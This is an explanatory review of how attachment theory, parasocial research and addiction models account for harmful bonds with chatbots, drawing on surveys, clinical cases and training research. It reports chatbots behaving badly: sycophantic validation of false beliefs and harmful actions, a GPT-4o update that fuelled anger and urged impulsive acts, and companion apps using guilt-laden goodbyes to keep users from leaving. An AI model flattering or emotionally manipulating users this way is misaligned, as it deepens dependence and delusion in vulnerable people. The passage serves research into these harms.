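# Which Clinical Frameworks Describe Harmful Attachment to Chatbots

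## Harmful bonds with chatbots and how to test an explanation of them

Many people now talk to chatbots as they would to a friend. A companion chatbot is one sold or used as a friend, partner or confidant. ChatGPT and its rivals are general-purpose assistants, but people confide in them too. Most bonds with chatbots do no evident harm, but some end in grief, use the person cannot stop, isolation, delusion, or a suicidal or violent crisis. Researchers have turned to five older frameworks to explain these outcomes: attachment theory, research on parasocial relationships, behavioural addiction, folie à deux (shared delusion) and models of psychosis.

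### The reported harms

People can grieve when a chatbot disappears or changes character. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reported a US survey of 1,000 people who use AI for social or personal purposes, in which 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with it. Even a short absence can cause distress. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes spikes of negative posts in a Reddit community for users of the companion app Character.AI during outages, with some users describing symptoms of withdrawal. Someone who is grieving and someone who is addicted might both write such a post, so distress at losing a chatbot does not by itself favour one explanation over another.

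Other people cannot stop using chatbots. In an interview for UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California San Francisco, describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT the same question 20 times a day. Each answer is sensible and reassuring on its own, but no person is there to notice the repetition, and the reassurance may feed her anxiety.

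Some users pull away from other people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the full report on the US survey, found that 6% of users said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with others. It also found that 11% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family, though this preference does not necessarily mean they are isolated.

The most serious reports involve delusion and psychosis. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Clinicians do not normally count beliefs shared by the person's culture or religion. Someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot has feelings, but would change their mind if given good reason, is mistaken and not deluded. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality. Its signs are delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) and thought so disorganised that others cannot follow it. It can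 occur in schizophrenia, in severe depression, with some drugs, and in mania, the state of abnormally high mood and energy that marks bipolar disorder. "AI psychosis" is an informal label for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because the popular term implies a cause that nobody has established.

Suicidal and violent crises linked to chatbots have led to lawsuits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says a number of mental-health cases over the chatbot now form a single proceeding in California. Families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI in the United States, according to a headline linked in Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026).

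In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the newsletter Platformer put the numbers at 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, and OpenAI accepted some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. A larger problem is that OpenAI counted signs of distress whatever their source, so its estimates don't separate people who were suicidal before they ever used ChatGPT from people whom the chatbot made worse.

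However, much chatbot use looks harmless or pleasant. In the US survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, 16% said they feel worse, and 36% said they would not miss their personal conversations with it at all. Feeling better straight afterwards is weak evidence of lasting benefit, since alcohol can have the same effect, but it does mean that a bond with a chatbot is not a disorder merely because it exists.

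Neither the World Health Organization's ICD-11 nor the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR lists a disorder specific to chatbots, so clinicians must fit patients with harmful attachments to chatbots into existing categories or describe the problem without a diagnosis. Sarma's group is building a questionnaire that reuses questions from screening for gambling and gaming problems, such as whether the person has tried and failed to stop. It adds questions specific to chatbots, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot's company to that of family and friends, or believes that it is conscious. Sarma thinks a combination of these signs may be worrying, though no single one is necessarily a problem.

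### How many people use chatbots this way

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In the UK, the AI Security Institute found that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

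In the US survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of this group had used it to entertain themselves. A fifth of the group, or about one in twenty adult internet users, had turned to it when lonely, and 9% of the group had used it for romantic chat. Most were not using specialised apps: 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. The survey screened for users of general language models, so it may have missed some people who use only a companion app, but research confined to such apps would overlook much of the behaviour in question.

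### The chatbot behaviours that recur

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In the US survey, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

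Relationship-seeking behaviour is anything a chatbot does that builds a bond, such as claiming feelings, disclosing things about "itself" or showing personal interest. It is distinct from agreement, since a chatbot can profess love while correcting a user's arithmetic, or endorse a conspiracy theory in an impersonal tone. Studies that do not separate warmth from agreement therefore cannot show which of them causes harm.

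In role-play, the chatbot speaks as a character that the user or a company has devised. It is expected to go along with false premises, and the risk arises when the user stops treating the role-play as fiction. Memory lets a chatbot carry details from earlier conversations into later ones, so it seems to know the user. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so broadly. A chatbot is also available at any hour and never tires. One respondent to the US survey valued the sense that "there's always somebody there that wants to talk". The same availability allowed Sarma's colleague's patient to ask her question 20 times a day, more often than any friend or doctor would have tolerated.

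### How training produces sycophancy

A chatbot runs on a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents, to produce a base model. They then train it further to behave as an assistant, which is called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to train a second model that gives any answer a score, called the reward. Developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters judge an answer when they read it, and the procedure does not record how a user fares a month later.

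Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose the user has stated a false belief, and each possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. The standard model of such comparisons ties the raters' choices to the difference in reward, r:

P(raters prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If raters pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time, agreement earns one unit more reward than correction. Training then reweights the base model's answers in proportion to exp(βr), where β stands for how hard the developer pushes for reward. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, this gives:

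odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

If a model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training and the reward gap is 1, it will agree about 40% of the time after training at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. Training amplifies a bias the raters already have. If the raters prefer corrections, the same procedure makes the model more truthful. A model that never agreed before training will not start agreeing.

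Human feedback pushes models towards agreeing with mistaken users in a large minority of cases. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view or challenge, and had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them for each prompt. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

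Ordinary users show the same bias as the raters. In the experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants discussed conflicts from their own lives, among other tasks. They rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update within days.

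Human ratings are only part of the explanation, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base model to finished product, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt ("I think the answer is B"). When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answer, but every post-trained version dropped it more often than its base did. Some of those versions had been trained only to imitate example answers, not on preferences, so giving in to objections can also begin before human ratings are used.

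These were small models answering exam questions, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to conversations with someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them. But the tendency to give in probably matters more in such a case, because a person with a delusion will, by definition, object to the correction.

### Five frameworks and one test

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers. Applied to chatbots, it treats the chatbot as a figure the user turns to for comfort and whose absence causes distress. Research on parasocial relationships, which began with television audiences, concerns one-sided bonds with media figures or characters who do not interact with the person. The behavioural addiction model likens chatbot use to gambling, as an activity that the person has impaired control over, puts ahead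 of the rest of life and continues despite harm. Folie à deux, a term from nineteenth-century French psychiatry, is a delusion shared by two closely bound people, classically passed from one to the other. When the term is applied to chatbots, the chatbot takes the place of one of the two people. Models of psychosis are meant to explain why some people form and keep delusions, and they treat the chatbot as one influence among several on a vulnerable mind.

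These frameworks are different kinds of theory. Attachment theory describes normal development, in which everybody forms attachments and healthy people differ in how much they fear abandonment. Parasocial research comes from media studies and was never about patients. Only behavioural addiction, folie à deux and the models of psychosis derive from diagnoses, and most diagnoses require functional impairment, meaning damage to work, study, relationships or self-care. Attachment theory can therefore explain why a person mourns a deleted chatbot for a month without implying that the person is ill. An addiction model does not apply to a devoted user whose job, sleep and friendships are intact. More than one framework can apply to the same person, since a user who fears abandonment might also lose control of the habit.

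Each of the five frameworks can still be tested by whether it correctly predicts who is harmed, which chatbot behaviours matter, and what helps.

Plausible guesses about who is harmed can easily be wrong. In a youth survey that KEYT reported, feeling like a burden to others predicted dependent use of AI, while loneliness and the number of friends barely did. Folie à deux and attachment theory make different predictions about which chatbot behaviours do harm and what helps, so those predictions are worth testing. Folie à deux requires a partner that affirms the belief, so a chatbot that reliably contradicts delusions should do much less harm, however warm its manner. Attachment theory gives more weight to warmth and availability. Psychiatrists traditionally treated folie à deux by separating the two people, but attachment theory predicts that a sudden separation will itself cause distress.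 All five frameworks could explain heavier users faring worse, so that finding tells us little about which is right.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but according to Gault, the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led to chatbot use, chatbot use led to loneliness, or something else caused both. Sarma describes the same problem with psychosis, using the example of a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers at the onset of mania. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause. Long nights with a chatbot could also be an early sign, or they could bring on an episode sooner or make it worse. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no prior vulnerability, but adds that nobody knows for sure. To separate cause from effect, researchers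 need records that show whether the chatbot use or the problem came first, trials that randomly assign people to different chatbots, or occasions when a company changed a chatbot for everyone at once.

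## What attachment theory and parasocial research claim

### How the attachment system works

John Bowlby drew on studies of animal behaviour and control engineering to develop attachment theory. He thought the bond between infant and carer worked somewhat like a thermostat. The child monitors how easily it could reach a protective figure. If danger or separation makes the figure seem too hard to reach, the child cries, clings or goes looking for them. Once the child feels safe, it returns to play. Bowlby first described the goal of this behaviour as physical closeness, and later as the figure's apparent availability. Researchers now usually describe it as a feeling of security, which an adult can get from a phone call.

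Khan and Blagrove (2026) note in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* that Bowlby's list of triggers for attachment behaviour includes tiredness, illness, pain, hunger and unfamiliar surroundings as well as danger. They remark that a distressed user at three in the morning is both tired and alone.

Four features define an attachment figure. People want to stay close to the figure (proximity seeking) and turn to the figure for comfort when frightened or upset (safe haven). The figure's support gives them the confidence to do other things (secure base). They are distressed when the figure is absent or lost (separation distress).

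The developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth treated attachment as one kind of "affectional bond", her term for a lasting and emotionally important tie to a particular person, whom one wants to be near and misses when parted. Such a bond is an attachment only if the person also seeks security from the partner and uses the partner as a base for exploring, so someone can love a friend dearly without being attached to them.

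Ainsworth also studied how infants differ by watching how they behaved when a carer briefly left them in an unfamiliar room and then came back. Using this procedure, called the Strange Situation, she identified secure, anxious and avoidant patterns. Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver later extended the theory to adult romance. Psychologists now usually place adults on two separate scales. Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance, and attachment avoidance is a lasting tendency to keep emotional distance and avoid depending on others. A secure person scores low on both.

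The differences are clearest under threat. A secure person asks for support or draws on memories of having received it. People high in anxiety exaggerate their vulnerability and call insistently for help, according to *Extending the Transdiagnostic Model of Attachment and Psychopathology*. *Attachment style, thought suppression, self-compassion and depression* describes people high in avoidance as playing down their need for care, insisting on coping alone and avoiding intimacy. *Partners' Relationship Mindfulness Promotes Better Daily Relationship Behaviours for Insecurely Attached Individuals* traces the anxious strategy to carers who responded inconsistently. Calling more insistently can help get a response from a carer who answers only some of the time.

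### Whether a chatbot can serve the four functions

People can form attachments to nonhuman figures. Khan and Blagrove cite experiments in which pets gave their owners both a safe haven and a secure base, and research concluding that believers' relationships with God meet the definition of attachment. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) reasons by analogy that if people become attached to pets, they may also become attached to AI. Khan and Blagrove want researchers to make the case for attachment to machines criterion by criterion, as they did for attachment to God.

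De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, concludes that users of companion chatbots show all four markers. Khan and Blagrove, whose review covers both robots and chatbots, agree with earlier reviewers that no bond with either has yet qualified as an attachment. The two sides mostly cite the same kinds of evidence but disagree about how much it proves.

Proximity seeking is the easiest sign of attachment to find, because the chatbot is on the user's phone all day. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 users of the companion app Replika, in which some said they kept the app open while they worked and others talked to it over lunch or before bed. Khan and Blagrove would count this as proximity seeking only if the user sought out the contact, since people keep their phones nearby for many other reasons.

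Separation distress is the best documented of the four, because users have grieved publicly when companies altered or withdrew a chatbot. Khan and Blagrove accept this grief as evidence of an affectional bond, but people also grieve for those they never relied on for security. Khan and Blagrove add that an unresponsive agent is also a malfunctioning one, so researchers have to separate the pain of losing a partner from annoyance at a broken tool.

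An attachment figure must also be irreplaceable, and researchers can test this with artificial agents in a way they can't with people or animals. Khan and Blagrove suggest offering a user four versions of an agent: the familiar one with its memories, the same one without them, a copy with the memories, and a copy without them. A user with a real bond should prefer the original even to the copy with the same memories. The test makes sense for a robot with a body, but a text-only chatbot is indistinguishable from a perfect copy of itself, so nobody could prefer the original without being told which it was. The user can become attached only to the persona and the shared history. An update that changes the persona could therefore remove the attachment figure even if the app remains available.

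De Freitas's evidence for a safe haven comes from experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness for a while. Khan and Blagrove don't consider relief enough, since many things calm people down. They would want to see a person under stress turn to their own chatbot rather than to an equivalent one, and then recover faster. In the closest study they found, children with a robot at home touched it more during a staged separation, but the researchers offered no second robot for comparison. A person can also seek comfort from a chatbot without finding it. The anxious patient who asked ChatGPT the same question 20 times a day clearly turned to it when she was afraid, but she kept asking, which suggests that it didn't calm her fear as a working safe haven would.

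De Freitas concedes that the secure base has the weakest support of the four functions. In one six-week study he cites, students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not, but such studies rarely compare a chatbot with other kinds of support. Khan and Blagrove propose a stricter test, in which people work on a very hard puzzle while their familiar agent is absent, present but silent, or present and encouraging. In a fourth condition, an unfamiliar agent is present but silent. If the familiar agent is a secure base, people should persist longer when it is present, even if it is silent, and the unfamiliar agent should make no difference. This function is the most worth testing because it distinguishes a bond that helps people engage with the rest of their lives from one that keeps them using the chatbot.

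De Freitas's conclusion therefore goes beyond the evidence, although the function may still exist, since nobody has properly tested for it. The prediction that anxious people will seek endless reassurance from a chatbot depends on the chatbot engaging the same system that governs their closest relationships, which is still unproven. Grief requires only an affectional bond.

### What attachment theory predicts

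Attachment theory predicts that anxious and isolated people are most at risk. Anxious people repeatedly seek reassurance, and a chatbot can keep giving it after a human partner would tire of doing so. Isolated people have nobody else to serve as a safe haven. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites research by Xie and Pentina in which people became attached to a chatbot when they were distressed, lacked human company and felt that its replies offered emotional support. The theory is less definite about avoidant people. They may not want comfort from anyone, including chatbots, or they may welcome comfort that requires no commitment. Because the theory is compatible with either result, neither would support it much.

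A chatbot's responsiveness and constant availability should build the bond, and unreliability should make it harmful. In attachment theory, consistent care makes people more secure, so a chatbot that answered kindly and predictably for years should do its users some good. Harm should occur mostly around outages, personality changes and shutdowns, or when a chatbot is tender one day and useless in a crisis the next. *"Death" of a Chatbot* points out that companies make such changes without the user's consent, whereas human relationships usually break down gradually. De Freitas similarly expects abrupt updates to make users anxious about the relationship.

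Attachment theory covers much less about whether the chatbot tells the truth. It treats agreement only as a sign of care, and De Freitas lists validation among the features designers can keep because they support secure attachment. Anyone who thinks sycophancy feeds delusions would want validation to be among the first features removed.

De Freitas adds a second system. People are motivated to look after others who seem distressed, as well as to seek care for themselves, and a chatbot can appear to need looking after. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One example was the line "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who logs off then gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. Unlike the bare claim that people get attached, this account makes two predictions that researchers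 could test. If he is right, feeling responsible for the chatbot should predict withdrawal from other people, even among users who get the same amount of comfort from it. Increasing a user's attachment should also make the chatbot's guilt-laden goodbyes more effective at keeping them from leaving.

Attachment theory gives a reason not to take the chatbot away overnight. Losing an attachment figure triggers the distress that treatment is meant to calm, so the user is likely to search harder for the old chatbot or a substitute. It should work better to reduce use gradually while other people take over as sources of comfort and encouragement. Companies could help by giving notice of changes and keeping personas stable. De Freitas would also remove the chatbot's guilt appeals and other displays of distress when a user says goodbye. He does not think the bond itself has to end, and attachment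 theory does not imply that it must.

### When an attachment becomes a problem

The main objection to applying attachment theory to chatbot use is that attachment is part of normal development, so a clinician who calls a user "attached" to a chatbot has not established whether anything is wrong.

Insecure attachment accompanies many different problems. *A Pilot Study to Evaluate the Efficacy of Self-Attachment* quotes a large review which found it common in conditions "ranging from mild distress to severe personality disorders and even schizophrenia". Measuring attachment anxiety might therefore help to show who is vulnerable in general, but it cannot show whether a particular user will end up grieving, unable to stop using the chatbot, or deluded.

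So attachment theory needs an outside criterion for harm. The American Psychiatric Association's criterion, quoted in *Physiological Factors Linking Insecure Attachment to Psychopathology*, is met by either significant distress or functional impairment. Impairment is the more useful test for attachment to chatbots, because mourning is naturally distressing and a test of distress alone would classify ordinary grief as an illness.

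Attachment theory's concept of a secure base offers a second criterion, which is whether the bond leaves the user freer to work, study and see people, or whether the user does less of these things as the bond grows. A user could fail this test well before the damage is serious enough for a diagnosis, so it would be a good early warning if researchers had a reliable way to measure it in chatbot users.

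### One-sided bonds with people on screen

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in 1956 to explain why viewers felt that they knew the people on television. *Ghosting the Machine* (Banks, 2026) quotes their definition of the encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". A host looks into the camera and talks as if to a friend, and the viewer responds inwardly, but nothing the viewer does reaches the host. Over a long series, the bond can deepen, but only for the viewer.

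Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction, a passing illusion of contact during a programme, from a parasocial relationship, a bond that lasts after the programme ends. Groszman (2020), in *Revisiting parasocial theory in fan studies*, stresses that people can have such a relationship while fully aware that it is one-sided.

Horton and Wohl thought that for most people parasocial bonds simply add to a normal social life. Groszman reports that they considered a bond pathological only when it replaces all of a person's real relationships, or when it goes on "in absolute defiance of objective reality", so that the fan expects the star to return their feelings. Parasocial research therefore began with a rule for saying when a bond has gone wrong, which attachment theory lacks. The two conditions also match two harms that people report from chatbots, isolation and delusion.

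Researchers disagree about who forms strong parasocial bonds. According to the compensation view, lonely people use these bonds to make up for relationships they lack. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* (2026) uses this view to interpret its survey, in which low life satisfaction helped to explain why lonelier people had stronger bonds with media figures. However, Groszman cites a review that found no simple link between social deficits and the strength of the bond. In her account, social skills make such bonds easier to form, and the people most motivated to form them want intimacy but fear being vulnerable, which is close to a description of attachment anxiety.

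Both literatures also cover parasocial break-ups, meaning the loss of a character or celebrity. In 2004 Jonathan Cohen asked Israeli adults how they would feel if their favourite television characters went off the air. They expected reactions like those that follow the end of a real relationship, though milder, and anxiously attached viewers expected to suffer most. *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (2024) adds that these bonds are resilient in one respect, because fans can still rewatch old episodes. Users who lose a chatbot do not have this consolation, because even if they keep the transcripts, they can no longer get the replies they valued.

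The most clinical branch of this research is the absorption-addiction model of celebrity worship, which Lynn McCutcheon, Rense Lange and James Houran proposed in 2002. They distinguished three levels. At the lowest, people find a celebrity entertaining and enjoy talking about them with friends. At the next, they have intense and personal feelings about the celebrity. At the highest, they say they would do something extreme for the celebrity, such as breaking the law. The model holds that someone with a weak sense of identity becomes absorbed in a celebrity to feel fulfilled. As with a drug, the absorption can stop satisfying, and the person then needs more extreme thoughts and acts to maintain the bond.

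*Pathological Parasocial Attachment Associated With Suicidal Behavior* (2026) reports on a patient with schizoaffective disorder and borderline personality disorder. It likewise describes a spectrum on which admiration can turn into a dependence that compensates for low self-esteem. A single patient with two serious diagnoses cannot show that the attachment caused the crisis. The absorption-addiction model has a related weakness, because it describes an escalation over time, but questionnaires that people fill in once can only sort them into levels and cannot show that anyone moves from one level to the next.

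### What parasocial research predicts

People with a weak sense of identity or low self-esteem should be at risk, as should people for whom the chatbot has replaced everyone else. Loneliness is a less certain predictor because the studies conflict.

Parasocial research implies that the harmful behaviours should be those that create a sense of intimacy: a consistent persona, personal disclosures, talk of "us" and a tone that suggests the user is special. It therefore points to relationship-seeking behaviour more than to sycophancy. It also places less weight on help in a crisis than attachment theory does, because people bond with newsreaders without expecting comfort from them during a panic attack.

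If people can keep up a parasocial relationship while knowing that it is one-sided, an on-screen reminder that the affection goes only one way will not dissolve the bond. The reminder should help only users who believe that the chatbot returns their feelings, and a firmly deluded user will not believe the reminder. For everyone else, the better remedy is to make sure that the chatbot adds to human company rather than replacing it.

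### Whether "parasocial" is the right word for a chatbot that replies

Cambridge Dictionary chose "parasocial" as its 2025 word of the year, with a definition that covered bonds with AI as well as with celebrities and fictional characters. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine relationships at Syracuse University, thinks this extension is a mistake because bonds with chatbots don't fit the 1956 definition. She argues that the exchange is not one-sided, since the user and the chatbot each respond to what the other has just written. Both steer the exchange, so no performer controls it. Many chatbots adapt to the user over time, which allows mutual development. Users also put in effort, and some feel responsible for the chatbot.

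She relies on a minimal definition of reciprocity, as an exchange in which each party's acts depend on the other's, whether or not the parties are equal or have feelings. She observes that many chatbots must reciprocate because their designers made them answer every message. She also thinks the wrong word leads to poor research, because scientists who assume that chatbots give nothing back will not study how users and chatbots set boundaries, negotiate roles or repair trust. Outside science, the label suggests that users' experiences are unreal, which makes other people more likely to dismiss them.

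Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, take the opposite view. They regard the apparent conversation as "two lines of unidirectional communication", because the chatbot cannot grasp the situation that the two supposedly share. Users fill this gap by treating statistically likely sentences as the remarks of someone with a personality and intentions, and friendly touches such as "I" and "Certainly!" encourage them to do so. The user then gives the chatbot a role, such as therapist, and takes on the matching role of patient. The user's trust comes from these roles rather than from checking whether the answers are good. Maeda and Quan-Haase expect people with few social ties to be most susceptible, because they are more prone to anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to nonhuman things.

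Banks has the stronger argument about the conversation itself. Whether or not a chatbot understands anything, its reply depends on what the user wrote, unlike a television host's next line. Users and chatbots also influence each other over longer periods. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe users and AI systems as creating a shared setting in which preferences and perceptions change through mutual influence.

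But Maeda and Quan-Haase rightly point out that a chatbot expresses care but cannot take responsibility for what happens to the user afterwards. The minimal definition leaves this out. Banks replies that many social relationships are unequal, including those between parents and children. That is true, but parents are accountable for what they do to their children, and they lose something when a child is absent.

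The two sides also mean different things by "real". Banks says a chatbot is not imaginary, since an actual machine produces actual messages. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues call the chatbot a fictional character. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared reading a novel to a child's game of make-believe, in which a cup can serve as a stethoscope. A reader can know the story is invented and still weep. A chatbot's text is a prop like the cup, but the chatbot also responds to the user, so the two make up the story together. The paper's example is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to play a boyfriend named Leo. She chose his personality, and ChatGPT added that he had two other lovers. Ayrin says she does not believe Leo is real, though he has real effects on her life.

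These positions are compatible because the program, its messages and their effects on Ayrin all exist, even though Leo, the man with two other lovers, does not. Banks objects that nobody can be certain what goes on in any other mind, including a machine's, but Leo's biography would be false even if the chatbot had an inner life. The distinction also helps with diagnosis. Someone who grieves for Leo while knowing what he is has lost a character they loved, but someone who becomes convinced that Leo is a man trapped in a data centre, and stays convinced whatever the evidence, has a delusion.

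Voinea and colleagues worry that chatbots make it harder to keep fiction separate from reality. Unlike a novel, a chatbot conversation can continue indefinitely. It takes place in a window that looks like any messaging app, and the chatbot remembers the user's life and comments on it. They call this "leaky" fiction and think children, teenagers and insecurely attached people are most likely to mistake it for reality. They recommend well-timed reminders that the character is fictional, along with less first-person language, memory and personalisation. Attachment theory gives a reason not to make the last three changes suddenly for existing users, who would experience them as a change in someone they know.

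The word "parasocial" therefore describes a conversation with a chatbot poorly, but the bond is still unequal, above all in who controls it. Horton and Wohl's performer controlled the encounter. A user and a chatbot shape their conversation together, but a company outside it can rewrite the persona, raise the price or shut the service down, and the user can do little except leave. Parasocial research is still a reasonable guide to the effects of this inequality, such as break-ups and bonds that last even when people know they are one-sided.

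Parasocial research is a much poorer guide to harms that depend on the chatbot's replies. A television character plays the same scene to every viewer, whatever that viewer believes. But if a user suspects the neighbours of spying, a chatbot can go along with the suspicion, suggest a motive and ask the next day what the neighbours have done since.

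## What the addiction model claims

In the addiction model, harmful chatbot use is similar to gambling addiction, which involves no drug. Researchers disagree about which features of drug addiction a behaviour must share to count as an addiction.

### Griffiths's six components

The psychologist Mark Griffiths (2005), in *The biopsychosocial approach to addiction*, described six components that he thinks all addictions have in common:

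- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, even while they are doing something else.
- Mood modification: the activity excites, calms or numbs them.
- Tolerance: they need more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: they feel irritable, low or physically unwell when they stop or cut down.
- Conflict: the activity damages their relationships, work or other interests, or they want to cut down and cannot.
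- Relapse: after a period of control, they fall back into the old pattern.

Griffiths counts a behaviour as an addiction only if all six components are present. His rule of thumb is that a healthy enthusiasm adds to a person's life and an addiction takes away from it.

Salience can be hard to spot. Griffiths observes that smokers can get on with their day while smoking, so cigarettes may dominate their thoughts only when they can't smoke, such as on a long flight. People can also use a chatbot on their phone throughout the day, so its salience may show only during an outage.

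Tolerance is harder still to establish. Griffiths found that slot-machine players' heart rates rose by about 22 beats a minute during play, in regular and occasional players alike. The regular players' heart rates began to fall as soon as they stopped playing, so he suggested that they had to play faster or more often to stay excited. With chatbots, longer sessions are the usual sign of tolerance, but they could simply mean that the user has found more to do with the chatbot.

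### The stricter test for gaming disorder

The ICD-11 defines gaming disorder more narrowly, according to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or increased gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause significant impairment and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) adds that clinicians may accept six months in severe cases and must rule out other explanations, such as a manic episode.

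These criteria omit tolerance, withdrawal and mood modification. Critics of the longer checklists argue that many healthy enthusiasts have some of these signs. Musetti and colleagues cite a study in which 77.3% of regular gamers said games preoccupied them, and another in which "passionate" gamers played for more than four hours a day with few psychological problems. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* notes that gamers with and without the disorder both play to escape negative emotions.

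The number of cases can differ severalfold depending on the criteria used. *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* cites a study of high-risk adolescents in Korea. In that study, 32.4% met the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for internet gaming disorder, which include tolerance and withdrawal, but only 6.4% met the ICD-11 criteria.

### Why people keep going back

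Psychologists explain habits partly by reinforcement: people repeat an act when its result is rewarding. The reward can be something pleasant, such as a flattering reply (positive reinforcement), or relief from something unpleasant, such as worry or loneliness (negative reinforcement). The patient who kept asking ChatGPT the same question may be an example of negative reinforcement. If each answer briefly eased her anxiety, the relief would have made her more likely to ask again when the anxiety returned.

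For much of the twentieth century, researchers thought that people first took drugs for pleasure and kept taking them to avoid withdrawal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Some people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms are fairly weak.

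Robinson and Berridge's theory, first published in 1993, separates liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it. Cues such as the sight of a syringe can trigger wanting. The distinction came from experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their reward circuits stopped seeking food, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sugar solution in their mouths. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting but is not needed for liking.

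They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to cues associated with the drug. These people then want the drug more, but like it the same amount or less. In a ten-year study they cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high. A user who still enjoys a chatbot could therefore be addicted to it.

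Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs but now think it also explains some behavioural addictions. Gambling cues provoke a stronger response in the reward circuits of compulsive gamblers than in those of other people. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start to gamble, shop or use the internet compulsively when they take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors. None of this evidence concerns chatbots. If the theory applies to them, a user's urge to open the app should grow more than their enjoyment of it. Researchers can test this in a randomised trial by measuring both over several weeks.

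### What the addiction model predicts

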